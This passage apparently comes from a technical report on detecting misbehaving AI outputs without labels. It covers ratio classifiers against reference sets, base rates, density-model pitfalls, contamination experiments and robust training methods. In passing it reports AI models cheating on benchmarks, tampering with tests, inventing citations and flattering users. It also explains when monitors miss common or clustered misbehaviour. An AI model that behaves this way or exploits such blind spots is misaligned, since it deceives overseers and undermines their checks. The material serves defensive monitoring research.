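1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + λ, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ.

The first three numbers may be genuine and the other three planted, or the reverse. An estimator that could withstand 50% contamination would have to stay near the low group in one case and near the high group in the other. But it receives the same six numbers in both cases, and when λ is large, no single answer is near both groups. The result predates this proof; *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) credits it to Donoho in 1982.

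The argument assumes that the analyst has no other information. Davies and Gather point out that an analyst who knows in advance roughly where the centre lies can build an estimator that never breaks down. They also note that the symmetry is easily broken. If 1.5 + λ becomes 1.51 + λ, the two groups no longer have the same shape, and one can construct an estimator that picks out the low group however large λ becomes. Normal outputs and misbehaviour are unlikely to be exact mirror images, so their shapes will usually differ, but somebody still has to know which shape is the normal one to make use of the difference.

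*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that learning from mostly bad data can require only a few verified items. When less than half of the data are genuine, the paper's algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This works because bad data that resemble the genuine data can bias an estimate only slightly, and bad data that differ a lot form their own clusters. The verified items are then used to choose from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a roughly fixed number of checks.

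This gives some theoretical support for reading a few answers from each component of a mixture model, but the candidate estimates may be inaccurate. For the mean of data with standard deviation σ, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of at most about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 10% of outputs are normal (α = 0.1), that is more than three standard deviations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that methods that use trusted data to choose from such a list inherit the candidates' inaccuracy. A detector built on such an estimate could miss misbehaviour that lies close to normal outputs.

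### Comparing the outputs with a reference set

An operator with two batches of outputs can do better, provided that misbehaviour is more common in one than in the other. Let the outputs being judged have prevalence π and the reference set have contamination ε. Their densities are

q_out(x) = (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x) and q_ref(x) = (1 − ε)p₀(x) + εp₁(x).

The quantity that a monitor ideally wants is L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), which is high for outputs that are typical of misbehaviour and rare among normal outputs. Ranking by L gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Nobody can compute L without labels, but the ratio of the two batches depends on it in a simple way:

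r(x) = q_out(x)/q_ref(x) = [(1 − π) + πL(x)] / [(1 − ε) + εL(x)].

The slope of r with respect to L is

(π − ε) / [(1 − ε) + εL]².

The denominator is always positive, so r rises with L exactly when π is greater than ε, and ranking outputs by r then gives the same order as ranking them by L. If π equals ε, r is 1 everywhere and carries no information. If π is smaller than ε, the order reverses.

| Prevalence π | Contamination ε | r where only normal outputs occur | r where only misbehaviour occurs |
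|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 | no upper limit |
| 50% | 2% | 0.51 | 25 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.29 | 0.33 |

The ranking is therefore still correct even when misbehaviour makes up most of the outputs and half of the reference set. The operator does not need to estimate π or ε, and only has to train an ordinary classifier to tell the two batches apart and use its score as the anomaly score. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved the result in this form for particle physics, where detectors record unlabelled mixtures of particle jets from quarks and gluons. The result also explains why the signal in Zhong and colleagues' comparisons weakens when every group of runs contains the same misbehaviour.

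The ranking is correct only with unlimited data, and small differences between the batches need a lot of it. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula for the size of the signal. If a score separates misbehaviour from normal outputs with an AUROC of A, it separates the two batches with an AUROC of

½ + (π − ε)(A − ½).

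Even a perfect score reaches only 0.55 when π is 50% and ε is 40%, so the classifier has to learn from a small difference. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(π − ε), which makes it five times as large in this case as with a clean reference set. Metodiev and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with two bell curves. Their classifier matched one trained on true labels when the training set was large and the two shares were far apart.

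#### When misbehaviour looks normal

A clean reference set does not by itself guarantee a good ranking. A detector that learns only from the reference set flags outputs where p₀ is low, and misbehaviour may occur where p₀ is high. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, trace this weakness to the assumption of evenly spread anomalies and recommend using the unlabelled outputs as well. With ε = 0, the ratio becomes

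r(x) = (1 − π) + πL(x),

which gives the right order for any kind of misbehaviour, as long as π is above zero. A single misbehaving output in a dense normal region is invisible, but a thousand of them make the region denser than the reference set predicts. Common misbehaviour is easier to detect in this way than rare misbehaviour.

Blanchard and colleagues tested this on 18 standard datasets by treating one class as normal and the other as novel. One detector used only the density of the normal examples, and the other used the ratio of the density of the unlabelled examples to that of the normal examples. The table shows the AUROC on two of the datasets.

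| Dataset | Normal examples only | Ratio, π = 50% | Ratio, π = 20% | Ratio, π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| Heart | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 |

On the ionosphere data, the first detector ranked most novel items as more normal than the normal ones, even though its reference set was clean. The ratio corrected this. On the heart data, the ratio helped only at 50% prevalence and made detection worse when novel items were rarer. Across all 18 datasets, the ratio beat the simple density on 14 at 50% prevalence, 8 at 20% and 7 at 10%. Some batches had fewer than ten novel examples at 10% prevalence, so larger batches would probably have changed these counts.

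As a compromise, Blanchard and colleagues also tried adding artificial points, spread evenly over the space, to the unlabelled data. The method then behaves like a density detector when real anomalies are scarce, but the real anomalies outweigh the artificial points when they are common. Versions of this hybrid had the best average rank at anomaly rates of 10% and 20%, which makes it a sensible default for an operator who doesn't know whether misbehaviour is common.

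#### What the comparison takes for granted

Somebody has to know which batch is cleaner, because the data alone cannot show it. Swapping the words "normal" and "misbehaviour" turns π into 1 − π and ε into 1 − ε, which reverses the inequality between them but leaves the data unchanged. The lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describe the method as strictly speaking unsupervised, but add that physicists always assume they know which of their samples contains more of the signal. The equivalent for AI would be a reason to believe that, for example, an older model cheated less than its successor.

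The derivation also assumes that p₀ and p₁ are the same for both batches. A harmless change in what normal outputs look like, called benign drift, violates this assumption. Suppose test tampering rises from 1% of the reference set to 20% of this month's outputs, a ratio of 20. In the same month, a company launches a product, and harmless answers about it rise from 0.1% to 5%. Their ratio is 50, so a reviewer reads all of them before the first case of tampering. A clean reference set does not prevent this. Collecting both batches in the same period and on the same tasks helps more, because it minimises the differences between them other than the misbehaviour.

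If p₁ changes, the comparison can work for one kind of misbehaviour and fail for another, so the condition has to hold for each kind separately. Suppose total misbehaviour rises from 10% to 20%, but invented citations fall from 8% to 4% while test tampering rises from 2% to 16%. If the kinds don't overlap, tampering has a ratio of 8, normal outputs have 0.89 and invented citations have 0.5. The detector will rank invented citations below normal outputs, even though π is twice ε.

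### Estimating the amount of misbehaviour

Ranking outputs does not require π, but an operator will often want to know it anyway. With a clean reference set, it is easy to obtain a lower bound. Take any type of output A. Normal outputs alone contribute at least (1 − π) times A's share of the reference set, so

π ≥ 1 − (share of A in the outputs)/(share of A in the reference set).

If straightforward bug fixes make up 10% of a clean reference set but only 7% of the new outputs, at least 30% of the new outputs must come from a different distribution. Assuming no benign drift, those outputs are misbehaviour. Blanchard and colleagues search over many possible categories of output to compute a lower bound on this share that allows for sampling error. If the bound is above zero, the operator can conclude with a stated confidence that the new outputs contain misbehaviour.

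An upper bound on the share of misbehaviour is harder to get, because some misbehaviour may look exactly like normal output, as the git log command did in Zhong and colleagues' example, and no amount of data would reveal it. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share that could explain the difference between the batches. This equals the true share only if the misbehaviour is a "proper novelty", meaning that no part of p₁ is a copy of p₀. They prove that even under this condition, no useful upper bound can hold for every possible kind of misbehaviour when outputs can vary continuously, since p₁ may be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from p₀. This kind of comparison therefore can't establish that a model behaves well, although it can show that a model misbehaves.

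If the reference set also contains misbehaviour, the operator has to estimate two unknown shares, π for the outputs and ε for the reference set. Menon and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, both can be estimated from the range of a classifier's scores. The table of ratios illustrates the idea. If some outputs occur only in normal behaviour and others only in misbehaviour, the lowest and highest values of r are (1 − π)/(1 − ε) and π/ε. Values of 0.51 and 25 then imply a π of 50% and an ε of 2%, provided the operator knows that misbehaviour is more common in the outputs than in the reference set. Extreme ratios are hard to measure, though, because they come from regions where one of the batches has very few items.

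### How many alarms are true

A ranking does not supply a threshold. To choose one, an operator needs the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F, and Metodiev and colleagues describe a way to find them without labelling individual items in the test. It takes two small batches whose shares of misbehaviour are known. Suppose that these shares are 40% and 10%, and that at some threshold the detector flags 21% of one batch and 9% of the other. Then

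0.4D + 0.6F = 0.21 and 0.1D + 0.9F = 0.09,

and the only solution is D = 45% and F = 5%.

With these rates, the share of alarms that are true is

Dπ / [Dπ + F(1 − π)].

The next table applies this to 100,000 outputs.

| Prevalence π | True alarms | False alarms | Missed misbehaviour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 4,995 | 55 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 450 | 4,950 | 550 | 8% |
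| 10% | 4,500 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 50% |
| 40% | 18,000 | 3,000 | 22,000 | 86% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits detectors of computer intrusions because intrusions are rare. The top row supports this. Even if the detector caught all 100 cases instead of 45, only 2% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.045%.

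At 40% prevalence, false alarms are a minor problem and misses matter more. An operator who released all 79,000 outputs that raised no alarm would release 22,000 cases of misbehaviour, 28% of what they released, even though nearly every alarm was correct. Such a monitor gives good evidence that something is wrong with a model but is a poor filter for individual outputs.

The bottom row also assumes that D and F stay constant as prevalence rises, but D may fall sharply if the detector learns from the same pool of outputs it checks. If D dropped to 2% while F stayed at 5%, only 21% of alarms would be true at 40% prevalence, and the reviewer would find nearly twice as much misbehaviour by checking the same number of outputs picked at random.

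### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Another advantage of ratios is that, unlike plain density, they don't depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the two bell curves are measured on a new scale that stretches the region around 8 sixfold. The new scale loses no information, since anyone can convert the numbers back. But it spreads the misbehaving outputs over six times the distance, which divides their density by six and moves the tipping point from 14% to about 50%, even though the outputs and their prevalence haven't changed.

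Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that such changes can produce almost any ranking. If f is a reversible change of scale, the density after the change is

p(x)/|f′(x)|,

so density falls wherever f stretches the space and rises wherever f compresses it. (In several dimensions, the factor by which f changes volume replaces |f′(x)|.) Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum. Stretching a single coordinate by p(x)/s(x) at each point makes the new density equal to s(x) everywhere. A detector with perfect knowledge of the density could therefore give misbehaviour a high or a low anomaly score, depending on how somebody chose to represent the outputs.

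Fixing the overall shape of the data, as some methods do by learning a representation in which the data follow a standard bell curve, doesn't help identify anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a reversible change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

They also construct an image in which almost all pixels are shades of black and roughly one in a thousand is white. The black shades occupy a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the white shades, so black and white have the same density. The density detector flags one particular dark grey, which hardly anyone would notice, instead of the white pixels, which most people would call the anomalies. An embedding is also a choice of representation, and its designers usually optimise it for similarity of meaning, without misbehaviour in mind.

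A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels out. Plain density is also a ratio, with a uniform density as the comparison. Blanchard and colleagues point out that flagging low density amounts to assuming that anomalies are evenly spread, and what counts as "evenly spread" depends on the scale. Comparing the outputs with a reference set replaces this arbitrary assumption with real data.

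The proof covers continuous numbers such as embeddings. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar problem arises for text, from decisions about which texts count as the same. Suppose a model declines half of all requests, using a hundred wordings with a probability of 0.5% each, and gives one fixed false answer 1% of the time. Each wording of the refusal then looks rarer than the false answer, although refusals as a whole are fifty times as common.

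Even in the right representation, harmful outputs need not be unusual. If a model has flattered its users since its release, its flattery will have a high density and a ratio of 1, so neither kind of detector will flag it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related point about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the image belongs to a new category. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the classifier to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so a Mahalanobis detector using its features scored an AUROC of only 0.537.

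Even when a model's internal features contain the relevant difference, a detector may miss it among many irrelevant ones. For four larger classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given set of foreign images. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the foreign images, and in one classifier they examined, directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. An operator looking for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet has no examples from which to choose directions.

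## Experiments that plant anomalies in the training data

Theory predicts that contamination harms detection more when the anomalies resemble one another. Researchers can test this on ordinary labelled data, such as card payments or network traffic. They treat one class as normal and another as anomalous, hide the labels from the detector and put a chosen number of anomalies into its training data. Most of these experiments vary only the contamination ε and score the detector on separate test data, so raising ε does not change what the detector has to find.

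*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) found that most published experiments used between 1% and 10% anomalies and that a few went as high as 30%.

### Copying the same anomalies

The standard test bed is *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and security. Fourteen of the algorithms are unsupervised, including isolation forest, the local outlier factor (LOF), the one-class SVM and Deep SVDD. No unsupervised algorithm was statistically better than all the others across the datasets.

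One of their experiments approximates misbehaviour that is both common and repetitive. They split each dataset into training and test data, then copied every anomaly up to six times in both parts. At six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16.43%, which would take a detector from 0.80 to roughly 0.65. The AUROC of detectors that had labels hardly changed, with a median change of −0.05% for semi-supervised detectors and +0.13% for fully supervised ones. If "six times" means six copies in all, a dataset with 5% anomalies ends up with 24%, and one with 10% ends up with 40%.

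The drop in AUROC must come from the training data, since AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are in the test data. The data were split into training and test sets before the anomalies were copied, so the test anomalies were not copies of the ones in training. They became harder to detect because similar anomalies had become common in the training data.

*Sobolev Space Regularised Pre Density Models* (2023) repeats the experiment on 47 of the datasets and offers two explanations: anomalies are no longer a small minority, and copies make each anomaly stand out less. The experiment can't separate the two, since copying raises the share of anomalies and clusters them at the same time. Misbehaviour by AI models would probably cluster more than the anomalies in this experiment, because a habit shared by every instance of a model could produce thousands of similar outputs rather than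 six copies.

### Why scattered anomalies do less harm

Planting an anomaly in the training data mostly makes later anomalies that resemble it harder to detect. For example, a detector might score each item by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. If 100 planted anomalies are all of different kinds, a new anomaly has at most one close neighbour among them, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is still far away. If all 100 are of one kind, a new anomaly of that kind has 100 close neighbours and looks normal.

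Detectors that use means and covariances show the same difference. Suppose normal items follow a standard bell curve in ten dimensions, and 10% of the training data are anomalies at a distance of 10 from the centre. If the anomalies are spread evenly over all ten directions, on both sides of the centre, the mean does not move and the variance rises from 1 to 1.9 in every direction. An anomaly then has a Mahalanobis distance of 7.3, compared with about 2.3 for a typical normal item. If the anomalies are identical instead, the mean moves towards them and nearly all the extra variance lies along their direction. An anomaly then scores 2.9 and a typical normal item 3.2, so the detector ranks the anomaly as less unusual than the normal item, although the contamination rate and the anomalies' distance from the original centre are unchanged.

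Emmott and colleagues built 25,685 small benchmarks from 19 real datasets. In most of them, anomalies made up between 0.1% and 10% of the items. The anomalies were chosen to be either more tightly clustered or more scattered than the normal items. Each of eight detectors learned from the same unlabelled pool that it scored. On 44% of the benchmarks with clustered anomalies and 37% of those with scattered anomalies, no detector ranked the items reliably better than chance.

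The effect differed between detectors. Isolation forest had a typical AUROC of 0.75 overall and 0.68 on the more strongly clustered benchmarks, while the one-class SVM fell from 0.64 to 0.51. An angle-based detector scored about the same on both (0.72 and 0.74). It measures how much the directions from an item to its neighbours vary. This variation is low for an outlier because most of the other data lies in roughly the same direction from it. The clustering was mild compared with a set of near-copies, since a benchmark counted as strongly clustered if the variance of its anomalies was less than about 78% of that of the normal items.

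The share of anomalies also explained more of the variation in AUROC than the choice of detector did. In Emmott and colleagues' regression, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.65 if nothing else changes.

ADBench has a separate test with artificial clusters, and its ranking of detectors is quite different. The one-class SVM was the best unsupervised method and LOF did poorly, probably because the clusters were usually far from the normal data. Han and colleagues made them by multiplying the average normal item by five. A boundary around the normal region can exclude such a distant group, but LOF compares each anomaly mainly with its equally crowded neighbours. Emmott and colleagues instead took their anomalies from real classes that often overlapped with the normal ones. An operator choosing between these detectors would therefore need to know both whether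 misbehaviour is clustered and how far the cluster lies from normal behaviour.

### Contamination curves from 0% to 10%

Other experiments raise contamination in steps. In the paper that introduced Deep Isolation Forest, Xu and colleagues added or removed anomalies to vary their share of the training data from 0% to 10%. They used tabular datasets, several of them on network attacks. They compared their method with the ordinary isolation forest, three of its variants and four ensembles of neural networks, one based on Deep SVDD, and tested each detector on the original data.

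AUROC generally fell as contamination rose. Deep Isolation Forest was the most robust method on most datasets, and the neural ensembles were more robust than the other isolation methods. But three of the four ensembles were unstable on R8, a collection of news articles, and the fourth was unstable on a dataset of backdoor attacks.

One ensemble performed better on the Shuttle dataset as contamination increased. The ensemble first uses a simpler detector to pick out likely anomalies, then learns from them as examples. The simpler detector worked well on Shuttle, so more contamination gave the ensemble more genuine examples. Common anomalies can therefore help a method that models them, provided that its initial selection is accurate.

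*RoSAS* (2023) reports a similar test with contamination from 0% to 8% on eleven datasets. Detection generally got worse, but most detectors stayed stable on three datasets, including a port-scan dataset. The paper suggests that the added anomalies there may have been isolated points, which would fit the argument about scattering.

### Sensor readings from a water-treatment plant

The most detailed comparison comes from industrial security. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. The data contain 449,919 readings with 44 measurements each, and 12% of the readings come from periods when the plant was under attack. Most detectors drew on about 277,000 normal readings for training, which the researchers contaminated in three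 ways:

- **Random injection** adds attack readings picked at random and presents them as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the normal readings.

Each method affected a number of readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. Because injection enlarges the dataset, the true contamination at the 10% setting is 9.1%.

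The researchers measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flagged every reading would score about 0.22 on these data. The last column of the table gives each detector's lowest F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated |
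|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | error when a network reconstructs a sequence of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | density relative to 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | error when a network reconstructs one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | boundary around the normal region | 0.81 | 0.75 |
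| Principal component analysis | distance from the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | rarity of each measurement on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based LOF | distance from large clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | number of random cuts | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that do best on clean data have the five lowest scores in the last column, so an operator who chose a detector by its results on clean data would have picked one of the most fragile. At their worst, three of these five do no better than a detector that flags everything.

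Random injection did the most damage, even at low contamination rates. At 1%, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.40 for LOF, from 0.85 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours and from 0.87 to 0.31 for the angle-based detector. LOF worked well at 1% contamination in the chatbot example, but that pool contained only ten misbehaving answers. The three neighbour-based detectors here used a subsample of 50,000 readings, of which 1% is about 500. Attacks last for many readings, and consecutive readings tend to be similar. If the subsample includes injected readings in proportion, an attack lasting 1,500 readings would contribute about 14 of them. That is more than the five or ten neighbours that two of these detectors use, and not far below LOF's 20.

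For detectors of this kind, the number of near-identical anomalies matters more than their share of the data. One per cent of a million logged agent actions is 10,000, and if those 10,000 are alike, they can fill any neighbourhood of the usual size.

The four most stable detectors summarise the data more coarsely. Adding 1% of attack readings to a histogram hardly changes the height of its bars. But coarser detectors also miss more attacks even when the training data is clean. In that case, isolation forest missed 42% of attack readings and LOF missed 14%. Isolation forest may be stable partly because it mainly catches blatant attacks, which a little contamination can't hide.

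#### Anomalies chosen to look normal

Similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection at low amounts, but its effect on the three neighbour-based detectors was severe at 10%. The size of the attack pool may explain this. The training portion of the data contains about 38,000 attack readings. At 1%, the targeted method injects the 7% of them closest to the average normal reading, which leaves most kinds of attack without a near-copy in the training data. Random injection at 1% uses the same number of readings but spreads them over all the attacks. At 10%, the targeted method injects 72% of the attack readings, so it also covers most kinds of attack.

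Coverage therefore seems to have mattered more than similarity to normal data. Ozbek and colleagues point out that closeness to the overall average is a crude criterion, and that someone who optimised the choice for a particular detector might do more damage. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but they tested only one noise level.

#### What the set-up assumes

After every contaminated training run, the researchers used labelled validation data to choose a new threshold. An operator without labels couldn't do this and might get worse results than those in the table. However, for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the random split puts neighbouring moments of the same attack into both the training and the test data. This makes the injected readings unusually similar to the test readings, which probably exaggerates the damage compared with attacks the plant has never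 seen. The setup is still a fair model of an AI system that repeats the same shortcut thousands of times.

All the results come from a single plant, and the researchers tuned some detectors more thoroughly than others, so the detectors' exact order in the table may not carry over to other data.

### Telling the detector the wrong ratio

Many detectors require the user to set the contamination ratio, the share of anomalies in the data, in advance. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) tested isolation forest, LOF and the one-class SVM with wrong ratios on six datasets of network attacks, card fraud and heart recordings. They expected accuracy to peak at the true ratio, but it did so only for all three detectors on card fraud and for isolation forest on one network dataset. In the other cases, wrong ratios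 mostly did not reduce accuracy, and some improved it.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the contamination ratio only sets the threshold in an isolation forest, as *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) also notes. A wrong value therefore doesn't change the ranking. Whether an unchanged ranking helps depends on the test data, and Masakuna and colleagues used test sets with about as many anomalies as normal items.

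Suppose the scores of normal items and anomalies follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and 10% of the training data are anomalies. If the user correctly enters 10% as the contamination ratio, the detector catches 33% of anomalies and flags 7% of normal items. If the user enters 30%, it catches 64% and flags 26%. This error raises accuracy from 63% to 69% on a balanced test set, but lowers it from 92% to 74% if only 1% of test items are anomalies. The study therefore shows that a wrong setting can do little harm when anomalies are common in the test data. It cannot show that the detectors withstand contamination, because the amount of contamination stayed the same.

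### Tests above 20%

A few experiments test contamination well above the usual range. *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) starts with two sets of sensor recordings in which 24% and 16% of the sequences are anomalous, then removes anomalies in steps of 4 percentage points to create cleaner versions. Every detector did worse as contamination increased.

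Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested higher contamination, up to 41.2% on heart recordings. On data from internet-connected devices, their sampling scheme implies a range of about 4% to 29%. Over that range, LOF had an average F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.56 when the researchers first removed suspected anomalies. Isolation forest averaged 0.39 without this cleaning and 0.53 with it. On the heart recordings, contamination did much less harm to an autoencoder, which averaged 0.90 without cleaning and 0.92 with it. These averages combine light and heavy contamination, and the cleaning became unreliable above about 23%, so we cannot tell from them how the detectors performed at the top of the range.

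*Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) comes closest to planting anomalies in half of the data. Its experiments mix one category of images or documents with outliers from other categories, up to nine outliers for every ten normal items, or 47% of the pool. Isolation forest stayed competitive with the paper's own method on two of the three image collections but did poorly on both document collections, where the one-class SVM outperformed it. However, the outliers were spread across categories. In the clothing-image test, they came from nine other types of garment, so each type made up only about 5% of the pool and the normal type was still by far the largest group.

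Anomalies probably make up more than 50% of the training data in some of ADBench's tests. Han and colleagues accepted datasets with up to 40% anomalies, and including each anomaly six times turns any original share above 14.3% into a majority. But the median they report combines these datasets with others in which anomalies remained rare, so it can't show what happens when anomalies are the majority.

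AI misbehaviour can easily fall outside the well-tested range, as it did when MiniMax-M2.5 cheated on Commit0 and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on MirrorCode. Extrapolating a curve that stops at 10% would be unsafe because detectors can fail abruptly, as the density detector did in the earlier example with two bell curves.

Most of these experiments use tables or sensor readings. ADBench includes text, which it converts to embeddings, but anomalies make up only 5% of those datasets before any copying, and they come from several categories. An AI model that has learned one rewarded shortcut would instead produce a large, tight cluster of text or actions. None of these experiments plants such a cluster at 30% or 50% of the training data.

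## Methods built to learn from contaminated data

Several research groups have designed detectors for training data that contain unlabelled anomalies. Like the earlier minimum covariance determinant, most of these methods repeatedly score the items with the current detector, reduce the influence of those that look most anomalous, and fit the detector again. This helps only if the first detector, which learned from the contaminated data, already ranks most misbehaviour as more anomalous than most normal items. The methods differ in how they treat suspected anomalies and in what the user has to know beforehand.

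### Removing the suspects

The simplest of these methods was developed for factory inspection. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) fits a detector to image features, removes the training images with the highest anomaly scores and fits a second detector to the rest. The paper assumes that most of the images show products without defects, because manufacturers try to make as few defective products as possible. This assumption is reasonable for a factory, but not for agent runs on a benchmark whose tasks cannot be solved honestly.

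Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, use several detectors to guard against the errors of any single one:

1. Split the training data at random into K separate parts and train a one-class detector on each.
2. Score all the data with every detector, and let each flag a fixed percentage.
3. Keep an item only if no detector flagged it.
4. Use the kept items to retrain the neural network that turns raw items into features, then start again. When the network stops improving, train a final detector on the kept items.

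When 10% of the training data were anomalies, this method's AUROC on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was 6.3 percentage points higher than that of the best existing one-class detector. On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, 10% contamination lowered the method's score by less than one point and the best existing detector's by more than six.

The filter also discards a lot of good data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 6% anomalies, when the filter caught 80% of the anomalies, only 28% of the examples it flagged were anomalous. By these figures, it would delete 17% of the data to reduce contamination from 6% to about 1.4%.

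Splitting the data does little against common near-copies because it leaves their share unchanged, as sampling does in an isolation forest. If the user splits the chatbot's 30% pool into five parts, each part has about 60 refund answers, so all five detectors are likely to make the same mistake. Combining their votes then doesn't correct it.

### Learning from the suspects

Deleting suspects wastes information, because real anomalies show the detector where normal data do not lie. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, train on the suspects with an opposite objective. In the version based on Deep SVDD, the network maps an item x to a point f(x), and the two losses are

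L_normal = ‖f(x) − c‖² and L_anomalous = 1/‖f(x) − c‖²,

where c is the centre of the normal region. Training works as follows:

1. Train briefly on all the data as if they were normal. For the image datasets, this took two passes through the data.
2. Take a batch of items and compute L_normal − L_anomalous for each.
3. Label the share α with the highest values anomalous and the rest normal. The user has to supply α, an estimate of the contamination.
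4. Adjust the network to reduce L_normal for the items labelled normal and L_anomalous for the others. This pulls the first group towards c and pushes the second away. Then return to step 2 with the next batch.

Fixing α prevents the loop from giving every item the same label. After training, the anomaly score is L_normal alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

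A "soft" version applies half of each loss to the suspects. For an item at distance d from c, the combined loss ½(d² + 1/d²) is lowest at d = 1, so a normal item wrongly marked as a suspect stays at a moderate distance. The "hard" version keeps pushing such an item away.

At 10% contamination, latent outlier exposure recovered most of the performance lost to contamination. On CIFAR-10, contamination lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.957 to 0.913. Removing suspected anomalies raised it to 0.935, and latent outlier exposure raised it to 0.949. On a set of thyroid records, the method raised the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.82, above the 0.78 the detector achieved with clean data, evidently because the hidden anomalies had become useful examples. But Qiu and colleagues made the planted anomalies for their tabular data by adding large random errors to anomalies from the test set, which scattered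 them and made them less harmful than clustered anomalies would be.

The video test is closer to repetitive misbehaviour because neighbouring frames look alike. The footage shows a pedestrian walkway, and the anomalies are frames with unusual objects or events. The table gives the AUROC at three contamination levels.

| Training method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
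| Removing suspects | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| Latent outlier exposure, hard | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Latent outlier exposure, soft | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

At 20% contamination and above, the hard version did much worse than no treatment, presumably because it had learned from too many wrong labels. The soft version did best of the four at every level but lost 15 points between 10% and 30%. An older method in the same comparison, which gets its first guesses from a separate detector, improved from 0.680 to 0.717 as contamination rose.

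An inexact α seems to be a smaller problem. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in α lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points.

### A calculation for near-identical misbehaviour

Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on a toy dataset of 90 normal points and 10 anomalies in two tight clusters, and it separated the groups clearly. But they had given the network three hidden units, each fixed at the centre of one group, so its features already distinguished the clusters. They did not test near-identical anomalies at 40% or 60% of the data. Below is a calculation for a simplified version of the loop.

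Suppose 1,000 answers have 30 coordinates each. Ordinary answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and the misbehaving answers are identical copies at a distance of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, the features stay fixed and the centre c moves instead. The initial training then puts c at the mean of the pool, and the loop labels the answers farthest from c as anomalous. The average squared distance from c is

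30 + 100ε² for ordinary answers and 100(1 − ε)² for misbehaving ones.

The user knows the true contamination and sets α equal to it.

| Contamination | Squared distance, ordinary | Squared distance, misbehaving | Answers labelled anomalous | Misbehaviour among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 81 | 100 misbehaving | 0% |
| 40% | 46 | 36 | 400 ordinary | 67% |
| 60% | 66 | 16 | 400 ordinary, 200 misbehaving | 100% |

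At 10%, the first guess is right, and the next centre lies among the ordinary answers.

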